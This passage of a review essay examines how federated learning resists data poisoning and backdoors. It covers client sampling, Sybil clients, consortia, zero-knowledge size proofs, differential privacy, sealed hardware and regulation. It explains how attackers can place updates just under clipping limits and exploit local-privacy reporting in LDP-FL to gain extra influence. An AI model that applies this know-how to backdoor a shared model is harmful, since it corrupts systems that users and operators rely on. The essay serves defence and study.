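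*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* tested backdoors under conditions closer to deployment. It simulated 100 clients with different data, processors and connections. The server picked ten at random in each round and used plain averaging. Between 1% and 10% of all clients were malicious, and the malicious clients did not enlarge their updates. Several backdoors still succeeded often on CIFAR-10 and on two text datasets. On tables of hospital and shopping records, most were weak or unstable, although edge-case backdoors remained effective on the hospital records.

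These results make the threat look smaller but do not rule it out. They are provisional because the preprint still contains a drafting note from one author to another and omits unfinished results on untargeted attacks.

One of the paper's arguments for optimism is too strong, because attackers who share an aim don't need the same client to return each round. The paper calls a five-round attack almost impossible because a particular client with a 10% chance of selection has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five rounds in a row. But if ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and in all of five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

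### Fake clients and small consortia

The 0.1% estimate also assumes that each client is a real device. A Sybil attack, in which one person runs many fake clients, could cheaply raise the share of malicious clients above that. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a production system should already keep fake clients out. They say a company that cannot do this should fix its attestation, which checks that requests come from genuine devices running approved software, before it deploys federated learning.

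This is sensible advice, but it makes the 0.1% a condition that each operator has to meet. Attestation also does not check the training data, so a genuine phone running genuine software will pass regardless of what its owner has typed.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that forged updates are unlikely in consortia of banks or hospitals, because the members have contracts with each other and use professionally maintained software. A member that cheated would risk legal action, and an outsider would have to break in and keep access throughout training. Members can also inspect their own records, which nobody can do for millions of phones.

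Their finding that tampered data does negligible harm in consortia comes from tests with 50 organisations, in which some of the organisations' customers or patients supplied the bad data. With 50 members of equal size, one entirely bad member has 2% of the weight, so the result is weak evidence about a consortium of ten. Peng and colleagues' experiments, with one poisoned client in ten, are closer to that case, and in some of them plain averaging did much worse than LFighter.

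Contracts don't prevent honest mistakes. The members of a consortium also may not always be hospitals. RAND urges Australia to build federated models with other countries in the region to detect disinformation and cyberattacks, but doesn't discuss poisoning. In a network of a few governments, each would have a large influence on the model, and hostile states would have a strong reason to tamper with one member's data.

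### Proofs about hidden updates

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that most defences have to compare. In the two Gboard models that used it, the phones clipped their updates before encrypting them, but a phone with altered software could have skipped the clipping.

Cryptographers have proposed that each client prove its update is within a size limit. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2023), the client sends an encrypted update with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that the update's overall length or its largest single value is below a bound and reveals nothing else about the update. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) also allows other checks, such as whether an update points in roughly the same direction as a public reference. Clients split their updates into secret pieces, help to verify one another's proofs, and leave out any update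 that fails.

The overhead of these proofs depends on the size of the model and the number of clients. EIFFeL took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit classifier with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. A Gboard round has 65 times as many clients and a model of 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and its phones may disconnect at any moment. Google found secure aggregation slow even without such proofs.

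Requiring each client to prove that its update is within the length limit prevents attackers from submitting forged updates that exceed it, which would matter a great deal in Gboard. Attackers can still scale forged updates to just under the limit. The proof gives no extra protection against an attacker who only tampers with data, because the correct software has already clipped the update.

### Privacy noise as a defence

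Differential privacy can certify predictions against poisoning, but the guarantees in use are too weak to certify much. Daly, Eichner and colleagues give values of ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for Gboard's models. If a model's average confidences in its top two answers were 0.90 and 0.05, the formula of Xie, Li and colleagues would give a limit of 1.45 attackers for the strongest guarantee and 0.11 for the weakest, so it would certify a prediction against one malicious phone or none, out of millions. A model that predicts the next word is seldom that confident, so the true limits would be lower.

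The noise may still help in practice. In the sum of a round's updates, Gboard's noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of seven times the clipping limit. 6.5 compromised phones pushing in the same direction can move that sum by at most 6.5 times the limit, so the noise would largely hide them in a single round. But Google's algorithm, DP-FTRL, keeps noise from building up quickly in the running total, while a steady push builds up in full. Over 1,000 rounds, that push could reach 6,500 times the limit unless honest phones counteract it.

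In the experiments described earlier, clipping and weak noise worked less well against backdoors in text, the relevant case for a keyboard, than in handwritten digits.

Local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise to its data or updates before sending them, can give attackers an extra advantage. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attacked three such methods in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*. The malicious clients trained the model to make more errors, and either added the required noise or skipped it. Adaptive versions of the attack adjusted the clients' updates so that Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean would not reject them. The attacks significantly lowered the model's accuracy.

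One of the three methods, LDP-FL, shows how the advantage arises. The server sets a range for each parameter, from $c-r$ to $c+r$. An honest client never reports its true value. It picks at random one of the two values

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

with probabilities chosen so that its average report equals the true value. An attacker can skip the random choice and always send the higher one. At ε = 1, this pushes the parameter 2.2 times as far as any honest value could on average, and at ε = 0.1, 20 times as far. Stronger privacy therefore gives a cheating client more influence, and each report looks valid because it is one of the two permitted values.

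A client with tampered data but intact software still makes the random choice as instructed, so its average report stays within the range. The attacks by Wang and colleagues require control of the client's software, so they don't show that tampered data does more harm under local privacy.

### Training inside sealed hardware

Google's newest system, described by Daly, Xiao and colleagues, changes what an attacker can do. Instead of training the model, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the server's operator can't look into. Only programs approved before the upload can decrypt the data. Google already uses the system for Gboard.

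The phone sends no update, so an attacker can't forge one. Someone who controls the phone's software can still upload invented data, but the server computes the update from that data. The attacker also no longer receives the shared model in each round, which makes it harder to fit a trigger to the model during training. For this kind of system, research on tampered data matters more than research on forged updates.

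Sealed hardware could also ease the conflict between privacy and inspection. A program inside it could compare updates, limit how much data each phone contributes or remove suspicious examples, and release only the finished model. Developers would still have to write these defences into the program.

That program would be public, since Google publishes the approved code so that outsiders can verify its privacy. An attacker could read the defence and design an attack around it, although the operator can load settings such as thresholds separately and keep them private. The protection also depends on the hardware, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that current versions have known security limitations.

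Trusted hardware on the client defends against forged updates but not against poisoned data. Intel's OpenFL system runs training inside protected areas of each participant's hardware, so the server can check which code produced an update before accepting it. This check does not detect mislabelled scans, because the approved code trains on whatever data the client supplies.

### Law and official guidance

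Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, in which attackers manipulate training data. The article doesn't prescribe a particular defence or set a share of bad clients that a system must withstand.

The duty would cover a federated model that scores creditworthiness, and many medical devices. The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and phone keyboards aren't on the high-risk list. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

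The US National Institute of Standards and Technology warns in its voluntary 2025 guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that attackers can get past robust aggregation by designing their attacks around its limits. It says that clipping and differential privacy can partly reduce the threat of model poisoning but usually lower accuracy.

### What operators could measure

Operators could settle much of the disagreement over the 0.1% estimate by publishing how many devices fail attestation and how many fake clients they remove each month. This would not reveal anyone's data. Neither figure would count genuine phones with tampered data, but both would show whether fake clients are a real problem. Figures for each language would be more useful than totals for the whole keyboard, because an attacker would probably target a small population.

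Xu and colleagues already publish the population size, the number of clients per round and the largest number of times one device took part. Operators could add the share of updates that reach the clipping limit, which the server can collect as a total even under secure aggregation. For consortia, the most important figure is the largest share of the total weight held by any one member. Members could also leave out one member at a time and report how much accuracy the model loses for each of them. A large change would identify a member whose data needs checking, though that member might be the only hospital with cases of a rare disease.

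The most informative measurement would be a controlled attack by the operator. Google has tested models for memorisation with the Secret Sharer method, which plants artificial phrases in the training data and checks whether the model has learned them. An operator could similarly use its own test devices to plant a harmless false association, such as an invented name followed by an unlikely word. It could train models that it never releases, with these devices making up 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of the total, to measure how many tampered phones a backdoor needs under the real sampling, clipping and noise. It could also record whether its monitoring detected the attack.
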